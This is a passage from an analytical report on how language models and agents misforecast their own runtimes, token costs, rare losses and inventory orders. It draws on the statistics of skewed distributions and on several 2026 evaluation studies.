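The paper's own method infers each task's difficulty from which models succeed at it, rather than asking a model how long the task takes. It then converts difficulty into human time with a line fitted to the logarithms of known times. On Cybench, 92.3% of its estimates were between half and twice the recorded time. A line fitted to logarithms gives something close to a median, so the estimates will add up to somewhat less than the true total. If errors of this size follow a bell curve on the log scale, the mean is only about 8% above the median,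 so the difference hardly matters here.

### How long the model itself takes

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text, and then timed them. The median ratio of forecast to actual duration was 6.1 for GPT-5 and 3.6 for GPT-4o. Two small open models, which Garikaparthi ran on his own hardware, tended to underestimate, with median ratios of 0.55 for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 for Qwen3-8B.

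For these two, the answer depends on how one averages the ratios. OLMo3-7B's mean ratio was 1.48, which suggests its forecasts are too high by about half, but its median ratio suggests they are too low by nearly half. A few quick tasks can dominate the mean ratio, as they do in the overrun measure that Jørgensen examined. OLMo3-7B's ratios also show compression across difficulty levels, at 1.15 for trivial tasks, 1.79 for easy ones, 0.69 for hard ones and 0.39 for very hard ones.

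Larger and newer agents forecast durations more accurately, but their forecasts still tended to be too high. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three agents 222 tasks from 18 existing test sets, including science questions, programming, office work on a computer and AI research. Two agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the third used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The paper appeared in October 2026, so these models are close to the strongest public ones of late 2026.

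The forecasting prompt began "How long will it take you to complete this task", then gave the task and an instruction to return a number of minutes. It didn't specify whether that number should be a mode, a median or a mean. Each agent then did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median runtime | Forecast ÷ runtime, averaged on the log scale | Typical miss, in either direction |
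|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | about 3 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 1.4 | 2.9 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 1.3 | 2.6 times |

All three agents had the same median forecast, so much of the variation in how far they overestimated comes from their different median runtimes. Sol looks like the worst forecaster partly because it finishes soonest.

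About 34% of Astra's runs and 37% of Fable's took longer than forecast. When a forecaster reports the mean, 31% of jobs overrun if σ is 1 and 40% if σ is 0.5. Under the outcome test, the agents' shares are therefore consistent with reporting means, but they don't establish that either agent does so.

Astra's results fit forecasts of the mean particularly well on two measures but not on a third. For a lognormal with σ = 0.82, the mean is 1.4 times the median and outcomes exceed it 34% of the time, and both figures match Astra's. But a well-informed forecaster of such means would typically miss by a factor of about 2.0, and Astra missed by a factor of 2.9, so much of its error has nothing to do with unpredictable runtimes. Forecasts that are simply wrong, and too high more often than too low, would produce the same shares.

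The agents may also have forecast something other than the measured runtimes. They were asked how long it would take to *complete* the task, but an agent can stop without having solved it. When the same agents did these tasks under instructions to work for a set time, their average scores on the comparable runs were between 55% and 62%, so many of the runs without such instructions probably fell short too. If an agent gives up early, an accurate forecast of the time to a full solution will look too long.

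### Comparing totals

A budget for agents' time needs to cover the total time their tasks take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report no totals for their 222 tasks, but the total forecasts were probably too high as well. When one task took ten times as long as another, Sol and Fable's forecasts were about eight times as long, and Astra's were about thirteen times as long. These forecasts therefore show little of the compression that causes a shortfall.

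A few tasks could still decide the result. One of Astra's forecasts was 80 hours, while the other 221 would add up to 55 hours if each were at the median of 15 minutes. Astra's total could look too high or reasonable depending on how long that one task took. An evaluator should report such a total with and without its largest cases.

Averages are available for an earlier experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, in which two agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. Each agent had to print its forecast as the first line of its output and then do the work. Garikaparthi gives runtimes and ratios for six tasks requiring tool use, such as building a web page or a set of tests, which are enough to calculate approximate totals.

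| Agent and tasks | Average forecast | Average runtime | Total actual ÷ total forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, rebuilding programs | 99 min | 85 min | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5, rebuilding programs | 72 min | 17.5 min | 0.24 |
| GPT-5, six tasks with tools | 9.9 min | 0.9 min | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, six tasks with tools | 7.0 min | 6.9 min | 0.98 |

None of these totals is too low. Two are close to 1, as we would expect on the outcome test if a forecaster reports means. But neither agent seems to have forecast means well.

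Opus 4.8 forecast roughly an hour and a half for most programs, but its actual runtimes ranged from 10 to 177 minutes. A task that took ten times as long got a forecast only 1.7 times as long. GPT-5.5 made similarly flat forecasts but finished about five times faster than Opus 4.8, so its total forecast was four times too high. On the programs that Opus 4.8 finished in under 25 minutes, it overestimated by as much as GPT-5.5 did. Its total forecast was close because its runtimes happened to average near its usual guess, and similar forecasts would be far too low for a set of longer programs.

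GPT-4o's total is even less meaningful. Its forecasts were 11 and 15 times too high for the two tasks it finished within seconds and too low for three of the other four, so the errors cancelled in the total. The four long runs all lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, which suggests that a ten-minute limit stopped them, and only a third of GPT-4o's tasks succeeded. Without a limit, the runs might have taken much longer, making the total forecast too low. This is similar to the problem of missing cases, except that the slow jobs remain in the data with durations that are too short.

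More information about the task didn't reliably improve forecasts. In another preliminary experiment on rebuilding programs, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko first gave Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only the task description, then added documentation, and then also let them try out the program. The forecasts didn't become more accurate, and Sol predicted longer durations with each addition.

### Whose time does the question ask about?

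An appendix to *AgentTime* tests how much the wording of the question affects the forecasts. In about 4,100 separate sessions, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol forecast how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's forecasts for a human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long.

Smaller wording changes had much less effect. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the forecasts by a factor of 1.11 for Fable and 1.07 for Sol. Replacing the skilled professional with "a human expert" changed them by 3% in either direction. None of these versions asked for an average or a most likely time, so the experiment measures the effect of who does the work, not of which summary the user wants.

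The question "How long will this migration take?" doesn't specify who will do the migration or whether the answer should be the mode or the mean. In the running example, the mean is 4.5 times the mode, and misunderstanding who will do the work could change the answer almost as much as confusing the two. A manager who gets a low number may be looking at a forecast for an AI agent instead of a typical value for the company's engineers.

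The gap between the forecasts for people and for agents also grew with the size of the task. Neither model forecast an advantage for itself on short tasks, but the forecast advantage reached about tenfold on long ones. Fable forecast that rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua, would take it 480 minutes and would take a human 240,000 minutes, which is about two years of full-time work. The models sometimes named the program's original developer, so they were apparently drawing on what they had read about that person's work.

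### Why forecasts of an agent's own time can be too high

Training on text about human work would explain these overestimates more simply than a preference for the mean. Training text contains many accounts of how long people take to fix a bug or write a report. Garikaparthi points out that a model has no comparable information about its own speed, which depends on the hardware, the number of other users and the delays of its tools. A model that starts from human times and reduces them too little will overestimate how long its own work takes.

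Such a model could start from a typical human time and still forecast a longer time than the agent's average. Suppose a repair most likely takes a person 60 minutes, with a mean of 100, while the agent most likely takes 6 minutes, with a mean of 10. If the model divides the most likely human time by three, it will forecast 20 minutes, twice the agent's mean. An evaluator who looked only at the overestimate would conclude that the model wasn't reporting typical values.

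Several findings fit this account. Garikaparthi asked GPT-5 which of two tasks would take it longer, using pairs in which the harder-sounding task finished sooner. It was right on only 2 of 11 pairs, fewer than expected from guessing, so it seems to have judged by how difficult the tasks sounded. But he deliberately chose pairs for which judging this way gives the wrong answer, and some differed by less than a second, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary pairs of tasks.

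Agents are also poor at judging their own speed without clues to the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken. Sol was typically off by only 7% when it could see the timestamps in its record of the work. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to a factor of about 2.6.

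Telling a model about an earlier error may improve its later forecasts. After Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off one of its forecasts had been, its average overestimate fell from a factor of 13.2 to a factor of 2.3. However, the second set of forecasts covered different tasks, which may have been easier to forecast. GPT-5 was still off by a factor of two to four on individual tasks, so it didn't simply divide its next forecasts by the factor he had given it.

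The account also explains why the same model can seem better or worse at forecasting when only its speed changes. GPT-5's median forecast was 7.8 times too long at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 times too long at the highest, and Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to the longer runtimes at the high setting. Qwen3-8B's forecasts were already too short, and slowing the model made them less accurate. Turning on written reasoning made it produce three to five times as much text, and its median ratio of forecast to actual duration fell from 0.78 to 0.59.

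None of this explains why models overestimate how long *people* take, where human times are the right starting point, but compression may be enough to explain it. If most tickets are short and a model moves every forecast towards the middle of the range, most of its forecasts will be too high, whichever summary statistic it is meant to report.

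## Are models' forecasts of costs and losses too low?

Coding agents mostly underestimate how many tokens their own work will use, although agents tend to overestimate how long their work will take. A general preference for typical values would lower both forecasts, so it cannot explain both errors. Few tests compare forecasts of monetary costs with real outcomes, and the known errors include both overestimates and underestimates. Whether forecasts of rare losses are too low depends mainly on the upper tail, which few tests have measured.

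### What coding agents expect to spend

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, with separate prices for input (text sent to the model) and output (text it generates). In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on eight models attempt each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified four times. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all now several generations old.

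Token use had a long upper tail. On average, the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Across an agent's runs on the same problem, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest.

The agents forecast these costs in separate sessions. An agent could read the code and run existing tests, but it had to return its expected input and output tokens instead of fixing the problem. The prompt used the phrase "estimated total tokens" and didn't specify a mode, a median or a mean.

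The forecasts were only loosely related to the actual costs. The highest correlation for output tokens was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5, so its forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation. The highest for input tokens was 0.38, for Kimi K2.

For every model, most forecasts were too low, and the shortfalls were largest on the expensive problems, so the forecast total is almost certainly too low as well. Forecasts fell furthest short for input tokens, where they stayed within a narrow range even as actual use grew into the millions. In Anthropic's test on software tickets, Claude's forecasts also stayed within a narrow range, but it tended to overestimate, so its total could have been too high or too low.

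The prompt included a worked example with an estimate of 1.27 million tokens, which raised the forecasts rather than causing the underestimates. When Bai and colleagues removed the example for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two models that could still follow the instructions without it, the underestimates became worse and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

Providers charge much less for input that the model has recently processed, so a forecast can underestimate tokens and cost by different proportions. But this input was still the largest part of Sonnet 4.5's bill at every stage of the work, so underestimating it can make a cost forecast much too low.

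### Typical runs or uncounted re-reading?

An agent works through a series of calls to its model. Each call sends the whole conversation so far, including the files the agent has opened, so the model processes early material again and again. If the first call sends L tokens and each call adds g tokens to the next one, then n calls use this many input tokens:

nL + g × n(n − 1)/2

With L = 5,000 and g = 2,000, a run of 20 calls uses 480,000 input tokens, and a run of 40 calls uses 1.76 million. Someone who counted each piece of text only once would forecast about 43,000 tokens for the 20-call run, about one-eleventh of the actual total.

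The squared term also lengthens the upper tail. If the number of calls is lognormal with σ = 0.5, its mean is 13% above its median. A cost proportional to the square of that number has σ = 1, and its mean is 65% above its median. An agent that reported a typical cost would therefore also underestimate input tokens by more than output tokens, so we can't infer the cause from the larger shortfall for input.

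The spread between repeated runs is more informative. If the longest of four runs typically uses twice as many tokens as the shortest, σ is about 0.3 for a single problem. The median token count is then only about 5% below the mean, and the mode about 15% below. Reporting either could still make most forecasts too low, since nearly 60% of correct medians and about 80% of correct modes would fall below the average of four runs. But such small gaps can't explain why forecasts barely rise while token use reaches the millions.

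However, an agent doesn't know in advance how much a particular problem will cost. Problems that look alike can differ greatly in cost, so the agent's predictive distribution should be wider than the spread between runs of one problem. The mode of that distribution could be far below the mean, and an agent that reported the mode could produce the pattern Bai and colleagues found.

An evaluator could separate these explanations by asking the agent to forecast the number of calls as well as the tokens, and then running each problem many times. Suppose the median run of a problem takes 20 calls and uses 480,000 input tokens:

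| What the agent does | Forecast calls | Forecast input tokens | Repeated runs above the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the median run correctly | 20 | 480,000 | About half |
| Expects too few calls | 12 | 192,000 | Nearly all |
| Counts each piece of text once | 20 | 43,000 | Nearly all |

The repeated runs also give a mean and a median for each problem. Four runs are too few to distinguish the mean from the median on one problem, but averaging over 500 problems would reveal a gap of 5%.

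Re-reading may also explain why token forecasts are too low while runtime forecasts are too high. A model can process cached text quickly, so re-reading adds far more to the token count than to the runtime. Models may also start their runtime forecasts from how long people take to do the work, but they have no similar human figure for tokens.

### Forecasts made during the run

An agent that has finished part of a task should find it easier to forecast the rest. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by agents using five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then replayed each run turn by turn and asked the same agent to estimate a range for the remaining cost or state that it could no longer finish. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required searching, SWE-bench problems and managing a simulated warehouse.

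Lin and colleagues recorded whether the remaining cost fell above or below the model's range when it fell outside, which most of the studies of ranges discussed earlier did not do. For all 20 combinations of model and task, and at every stage of the run, the cost was above the range more often than below it. When they asked for a single number at the start of the puzzles and the search questions, it was also too low more often than too high.

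Lopsided misses can come from a wrong belief about the distribution, but an agent that knew the true distribution would also produce them if its range extended equally far on each side of the mode. For the database migration, a range of two days on either side of the mode runs from 1.7 to 5.7 days. In this case, 4% of migrations take less than 1.7 days and 71% take more than 5.7.

The agents' predictions of success are better evidence of a wrong belief. On runs that eventually failed, the agents still considered success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. For Kimi K2, the difference was about 2 million tokens. A forecast that assumes success therefore leaves out many of the runs that use the most tokens.

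*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) forecasts an agent's token use without asking a language model. It fits decision trees to records of finished runs, using features such as the length of the current request, recent token use and the number of calls without progress. After each call, it updates its forecast of how much text the next part of the run will add and how many later calls will have to re-read that text.

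One run shows why the updates help. An agent answering a question about long documents produced its answer in the first call, using 131,059 tokens, but couldn't save it because the file already existed. Replacing the file and checking the result took five more calls. Each re-read about 130,000 tokens, so the run used 787,465 in all. TokenCast predicted 526,000 tokens at the start and 835,000 after the failed save.

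Across four sets of tasks and six models, TokenCast's forecasts after completed calls had an average error 27.8% lower than the best rival method's. For forecasts made before the run started, its error was 2.2% higher, and asking the agent was often the best method. But asking was only modestly better than always predicting the median of earlier tasks. For GPT-5.4 on coding problems, the average error was 179,000 tokens with the median, 152,000 when the agent made the forecast, and 144,000 with TokenCast.

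The prompt for the agents' own forecasts removed two of the ambiguities in the earlier experiment by explaining that later calls re-read retained text and by asking explicitly for the median and the 5% and 95% quantiles. The 90% ranges forecast at the start of a run still contained only 52.7% of the outcomes. Their score implies that the outcomes outside the ranges missed them by an average of about 315,000 tokens. These figures don't show how many of those outcomes were above the ranges, but the ranges were clearly too narrow, and unclear instructions about re-reading or about which quantile to report can't be the reason.

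TokenCast has its own limitation as a budgeting tool, because its final correction step minimises absolute error, which trains it to predict medians rather than means. In 288 of GPT-5.4's coding runs, the median use was 234,000 tokens. Capping every run at 604,000 tokens would still give a mean of 281,000, so the true mean was at least 20% above the median. TokenCast can predict part of that difference from the task, but even a sum of perfect medians would be somewhat too low for a company paying for all the runs.

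### Costs and awards in money

In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the warehouse task is the closest to an ordinary budget. They built it from real business data. The agent buys and allocates stock over 24 simulated weeks and forecasts its remaining spending in dollars, along with time and storage space. The dollar amounts don't include re-reading text, and every run lasts 12 turns, so neither of the main reasons for low token forecasts applies to spending. The forecast ranges were still too low more often than too high. For spending, projecting the average so far forward was often about as accurate as the agent's forecast.

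These costs come from a simulation, and few studies compare a model's own money estimates with real payments. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) compares models' estimates with awards by the European Court of Human Rights for non-financial harm, such as distress. Models given the details of a case didn't reliably beat a rule that always predicted the median award in the training cases. Step-by-step reasoning, similar past cases and access to a legal knowledge base changed the answers but didn't reliably correct them.

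The models had trouble recognising which cases would receive no money and predicting the size of the other awards. Some of the largest errors were overestimates. In cases with many applicants, a model sometimes multiplied an amount per person by the number of people, whereas the Court usually sets one figure for the whole case. A few such errors could make a total far too high even if most of the forecasts were too low. These errors come from a mistake about how the Court sets awards, not from the choice between reporting a typical award and an expected value.

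In insurance, by contrast, a model can contribute to a cost forecast without estimating any dollar amounts. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), a model used medical records and adjusters' notes to sort claims into minor, moderate and major. The chain ladder, a standard actuarial method, then projected each group's final cost from how earlier claims had grown. On a demonstration set of claims with a known final cost of $28.13 million, the forecast was $28.16 million.

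The 0.1% error makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because claims already recorded made up $27.3 million of the total. The error on the remaining cost was 4.0%. The result also isn't evidence that the model could have estimated the costs itself, because the chain ladder takes the amounts from records of actual claims, including the expensive ones. A tendency in the model to report typical values therefore wouldn't directly lower the total.

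### The expected loss from a rare incident

Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of a serious security incident, and that the loss from an incident is lognormal with a median of $1 million and σ = 2. The expected yearly loss is the probability of an incident times the mean loss. Using another summary of the loss changes the result enormously:

| Summary of the loss | Loss per incident | 5% of that loss |
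|---|---|---|
| Mode | $18,000 | $900 |
| Median | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Mean | $7.4 million | $370,000 |

Only the last row gives the expected yearly loss. Using the median loss instead gives a figure more than seven times too low, even if the model's estimates of the median and the probability of an incident are both exactly right. A model that doubled the true probability to 10% but used the right mean loss would be wrong by only a factor of two. Testing only the accuracy of a model's probabilities may therefore miss the larger error.

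The worst tenth of incidents cost more than $13 million each and account for 76% of the expected loss, but the company would suffer one only about once in 200 years. It has a 60% chance of going ten years without any incident, so it could hardly ever tell from its own records that a forecast of $50,000 was too low.

The result is also very sensitive to σ, which is hard to estimate from a few incidents. With the same median, the expected yearly loss is about $154,000 if σ is 1.5 and $1.1 million if σ is 2.5. If the mean is infinite, as it is in some of the cyber-loss estimates that Chen and Wang collected, the calculation has no finite result without a cap on the loss.

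### Panels of model-played experts

When records are too sparse to estimate a risk, organisations often ask a panel of experts. In the Delphi method, which the RAND research institute developed in the 1950s, the experts first give estimates and reasons independently. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave every role to a language model. A typical panel had five invented experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and another instance of the model acted as facilitator between the two rounds of estimates.

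Lorenz and Fritz generally took the mean of the panel members' final single estimates, but used the median for skewed quantities. When the final answers were 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, Lorenz and Fritz combined the members' distributions with equal weights.

The panels did well at predicting how often AI agents succeed in tests of hacking skill, a task with known answers. The members saw the results of other agents, and a single round of estimates by GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 was typically wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. These success rates can't exceed 100%, so the result is weak evidence about how well the panels forecast quantities with long tails.

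For risks without known answers, the models' forecasts can be compared with those of human experts. The model panels' medians were close to the human experts' when a question stayed near a known baseline, but diverged when the experts had to extrapolate, particularly on open-ended counts. For example, starting from a baseline of 10, the panels estimated how many criminal groups would attempt ransomware attacks if they had access to a very capable AI. The final medians were 30 for the human experts, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1.

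Models do not always report typical values, as one question about ransoms shows. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay about $550,000 on average. Four of the five members of each model panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the expected ransom across all successful attacks. Most victims pay nothing, so the median and the mode are both zero, and these members were using a mean. The question's wording supported this reading.

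The study required the ransom amount for victims who pay, which the human experts had given. If a risk model later multiplied the $165,000 by 30% again, the expected ransom would fall to $49,500. A correct mean can therefore make a forecast too low if it is the mean of a different quantity. Once Lorenz and Fritz stated that the amount was conditional on payment, every member's first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

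The discussion between rounds made the original error worse. One Opus 4.1 member had understood the question as intended and estimated $575,000. After the mediator reported an average of $254,000 and mentioned that one expert was notably higher, that member lowered its estimate to $275,000. A Delphi process can therefore reach agreement by removing a high estimate that was right.

Lorenz and Fritz used two panels of language models to repeat a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level. For 2050 with high warming, both model panels had a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. The panels had to give the median explicitly, so the gap isn't the result of reporting a different summary statistic.

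The gap between the models' estimates and the human figure doesn't prove that the models are too low, since nobody knows the outcome for 2050. When Lorenz and Fritz also gave GPT-5.1 observations from after 2018, its medians fell by another 11% to 28% across the years and scenarios, moving further from the human figure.

Close agreement between medians is weak evidence that the means agree. Suppose a human panel and a model panel both put the median loss from the security incident at $1 million, but the humans estimate σ at 2 and the models estimate it at 1. The humans' expected yearly loss is then $370,000 and the models' is $82,000, even though their medians are identical.

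The ransomware panels show a similar gap among the experts' estimates. GPT-5.1's final median estimate of the number of criminal groups was 27, close to the humans' 30. In the first round, however, the average estimate was 27 for GPT-5.1 and 52 for the humans, because some human experts gave much higher numbers. These comparisons come from different rounds, and an average over experts isn't the mean over possible outcomes. But a risk analyst who pooled the estimates by taking their median would discard the high ones.

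Pooling whole distributions with equal weights avoids this problem, because the mean of the pooled distribution is the average of the members' means. But if every member leaves out a tail, the pooled distribution will lack it too. Members that share a model may all make the same mistake, and giving them different backgrounds does little to prevent this. In the ransomware study, members with different backgrounds but the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question in the first round and by 0.5 after mediation. Members with the same background but different models still differed by 4.4 points. The spread of a panel's answers is therefore a poor guide to the σ that an expected loss depends on.

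## What happens to a budget, a choice or an order built on such forecasts?

Adding up many typical values gives a budget that is too low. Comparing options by their typical values can reverse their ranking or do no harm, depending on how skewed each option is. When models decide how much stock to order, even giving them the distribution of demand hasn't guaranteed a good decision.

### Adding up estimates

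Jørgensen, in *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates*, gives the example of ten similar programming tasks. Each most likely takes 15 hours, can't take less than 10 and sometimes takes 40 or 50. The mean is 20 hours. He puts the median at about 17, although the curve he specifies has a median of 18.4. If the tasks are independent, that curve gives these results:

| What the planner adds | Hours per task | Total for ten tasks | Chance that the work takes longer |
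|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 15 | 150 | over 99% |
| Median, as Jørgensen rounds it | 17 | 170 | 92% |
| Median of his curve | 18.4 | 184 | 75% |
| Mean | 20 | 200 | 47% |

Only the means add up correctly. The total is always the sum of the ten tasks' durations, so the average total is the sum of the average durations, even if one problem delays several tasks at once.

Adding median task times underestimates the total because the overruns are larger than the savings. Each task is equally likely to take more or less than the median of 18.4 hours. But a task that takes longer exceeds the median by 6.9 hours on average, while one that finishes sooner saves only 3.7. A planner who adds medians therefore leaves out an average of 1.6 hours per task.

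The chance of exceeding the summed medians rises with the number of tasks, from 50% for one task to 75% for ten and 99% for a hundred. This happens because the shortfall grows in direct proportion to the number of tasks, while random variation in the total grows only with its square root. Going from ten tasks to a hundred raises the shortfall from 16 hours to 161, but raises the standard deviation of the total only from 22 hours to 71.

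Adding cautious estimates causes the opposite error and makes the total too high. Each task has a 90% chance of finishing within 29.4 hours (its P90), and ten of those estimates add up to 294 hours. The whole job, however, has a 90% chance of finishing within 230 hours, because ten independent tasks are very unlikely to all go badly.

Companies often make these mistakes. Jørgensen examined estimates from 44 software companies in Europe and Asia. Thirty-two summed single-number estimates that they hadn't defined or had described as most likely values, and only two calculated means before summing. Three added a contingency, but a company that doesn't know how far its estimates are below the mean can't know how much to add.

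Jørgensen also calculated how large the shortfall would be in two sets of real work. The average ratio of actual to estimated effort was 1.42 for 42 software projects and 1.16 for 440 small tasks at one Norwegian company. If the estimates accurately gave the most likely values, adding them would lead to overruns of 42% and 16%. Adding medians instead would still leave the total 21% too low for the projects, and wouldn't help for the small tasks, where the median equalled the mode. Jørgensen chose these datasets because he had them, and he can't be sure that the estimators meant most likely values.

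The PERT planning formula approximates a mean from a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. It doesn't solve the problem when the range is too narrow. Among five companies that gave such ranges, the median company put the minimum 20% below the most likely value and the maximum 20% above it, so the formula just returns the most likely value. Even with the correct 90% range of 1.9 to 52 days and most likely value of 3.7 days, PERT gives 11.4 days for the database migration, while the mean is 16.5.

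A language model that splits a project into steps, estimates each one and adds the results will make the same error if its estimates are typical values. Its total won't necessarily be too low, because models tend to overestimate how long short tasks take, which may offset some of the shortfall.

### Choosing between options

Suppose two contractors offer to do the migration, both charging by the hour, and their costs are lognormal:

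| | Mode | Median | σ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor A | $4,700 | $20,000 | 1.2 | $41,100 |
| Contractor B | $19,500 | $25,000 | 0.5 | $28,300 |

A manager who sees modes or medians will choose A, which costs $12,800 more on average. For lognormal costs, the option with the lower median has the higher mean whenever

σ²(A) − σ²(B) > 2 ln(median of B ÷ median of A)

Here, the left side is 1.19 and the right side is 0.45. With σ at 0.5 for B, the ranking reverses once σ for A exceeds 0.83. A model is therefore more likely to mislead the manager when it compares a routine method with an experimental one than when it compares two routine methods.

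If every option has the same σ, ranking by median gives the same order as ranking by mean. For example, three methods with medians of 10, 12 and 15 days and a σ of 1 have means of 16.5, 19.8 and 24.7 days. The manager will pick the right method from either list and will divide a fixed budget among the three in the right proportions.

The error also matters when the manager decides whether to migrate at all. If each day costs $2,000 and the new server will save $25,000, the best method seems worthwhile at its median cost of $20,000 but loses money on average, because its mean cost is $33,000.

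A model's ranking can also depend on whether the user asks for a price or a choice. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a preregistered study posted on the forum LessWrong, found this inconsistency in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Raising the reasoning setting reduced it in every model tested, but it remained substantial. A manager who asks what each contractor is worth could therefore be given a different top contractor than one who asks which to hire, even if the model's forecasts are the same both times.

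### Ordering stock when errors have unequal costs

In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders stock before knowing the demand, and unsold units are worthless. Suppose a unit costs 3 francs and sells for 12. The seller then loses 9 francs of profit for each unit short and 3 francs for each unsold unit. By the rule for unequal penalties, the best order is the quantile of demand with 75% of the probability below it, because 9/(9 + 3) = 75%. If a unit costs 9 francs instead, the best order is the 25% quantile.

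Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small open model LLaMA-8B. The prompt contained the price, the cost and a description of demand, which lay between 1 and 300 units. Each model placed 15 orders in a row, learning the demand and its profit after each one, and the researchers repeated every condition ten times. The table shows the average orders, along with those of people in an experiment by Schweitzer and Cachon from 2000:

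| Demand and profit margin | Best order | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, high margin | 225 | 182 | 176 | 148 | 177 |
| Uniform, low margin | 75 | 175 | 169 | 158 | 134 |
| Bell curve, high margin | 184 | 181 | 170 | 154 | – |
| Bell curve, low margin | 117 | 176 | 158 | 154 | – |
| Lognormal, high margin | 165 | 168 | 166 | 145 | – |
| Lognormal, low margin | 135 | 164 | 139 | 147 | – |

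With uniform and bell-curve demand, the models ordered too little when the margin was high and too much when it was low, as people do. The mean and the median are both about 150 in these cases, so confusing the two can't explain the errors. The models didn't move their orders far enough from the centre towards the correct quantile, and at the low margin they moved them in the wrong direction.

The amount of profit lost varied widely. At the high margin with uniform demand, GPT-4's average order would still earn about 96% of the best possible expected profit. At the low margin, the best order earns an average of about 114 francs per round, while an order of 175 loses about 85.

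The experiment provides little evidence about strongly skewed demand, although the lognormal orders look better and Liu and colleagues conclude that the error depends on how skewed demand is. The best orders for the lognormal demand, 135 and 165, imply a σ of only about 0.15, which puts the mean about 1% above the median. They are also close to the centre, so a model that always ordered 150 would do fairly well. The prompt described the lognormal demand only as skewed to the right, with an approximate mean and a range, so the models couldn't have calculated the exact quantile.

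In a later condition, the prompt included the formula for the best quantile, and demand ranged from 901 to 1,200. GPT-4o's average orders were within about one unit of the best order, and GPT-4's were 5 to 14 units off. LLaMA-8B still ordered 123 units too few at the high margin with uniform demand. GPT-4 sometimes calculated a quantity and then changed it. In one round with the formula, it wrote that the formula gave 225 but that it would order 210 to reduce the risk of a surplus. The paper lists this round under the low-margin condition, where the best order was 75, so the 225 was apparently wrong too.

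Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, ran a 20-round version with five models. They measured how strongly each model's orders stayed near mean demand with a factor α:

order = mean demand + (1 − α) × (best order − mean demand)

An α of 0 means the model orders the best quantity, an α of 1 means it orders mean demand, and an α above 1 means its order goes past the mean, even further from the best quantity. At a high margin, α was about 1 for GPT-4o, 0.7 for Qwen-2.5-72B, 0.405 for GPT-4.1 and 1.375 for DeepSeek-V3. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite did not anchor on the mean. If mean demand were 150 and the best order 225, GPT-4.1 would order about 195 and DeepSeek-V3 about 122.

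The two studies disagree about whether models overreact to the latest demand. Liu and colleagues found that models adjusted their orders towards it more often than people did, while Zhao and colleagues found that they did so less than people. The studies measured this differently, one by the direction of each change and the other by the correlation between orders and previous demand.

### Letting a formula place the order

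In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,320 inventory problems in which unsold stock carries over to the next period. They varied the profit margin and the storage cost so that the ideal probability of having enough stock, ignoring delivery delays, was 50%, 80% or 95%. They measured the share of periods that each method ended with stock left over. That share should rise with the ideal probability, although delivery delays keep the two from matching exactly.

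| Who forecasts and who orders | Stock left over, ideal 50% | Stock left over, ideal 95% | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula does both | 47% | 60% | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash does both | 74% | 76% | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash forecasts, formula orders | 59% | 69% | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast does both | 75% | 83% | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast forecasts, formula orders | 64% | 74% | 10 |
| GPT-5 Mini does both | 54% | 58% | 4 |
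| GPT-5 Mini forecasts, formula orders | 51% | 60% | 9 |

For all three models, orders responded more to the costs when the model supplied only the forecasts and a standard formula set the order. In one case, with steady demand, a four-period delivery delay and a storage cost equal to the profit margin, Gemini 3 Flash earned 1.5% of the theoretical maximum when it placed the orders itself, compared with 44.5% when the formula used its forecasts.

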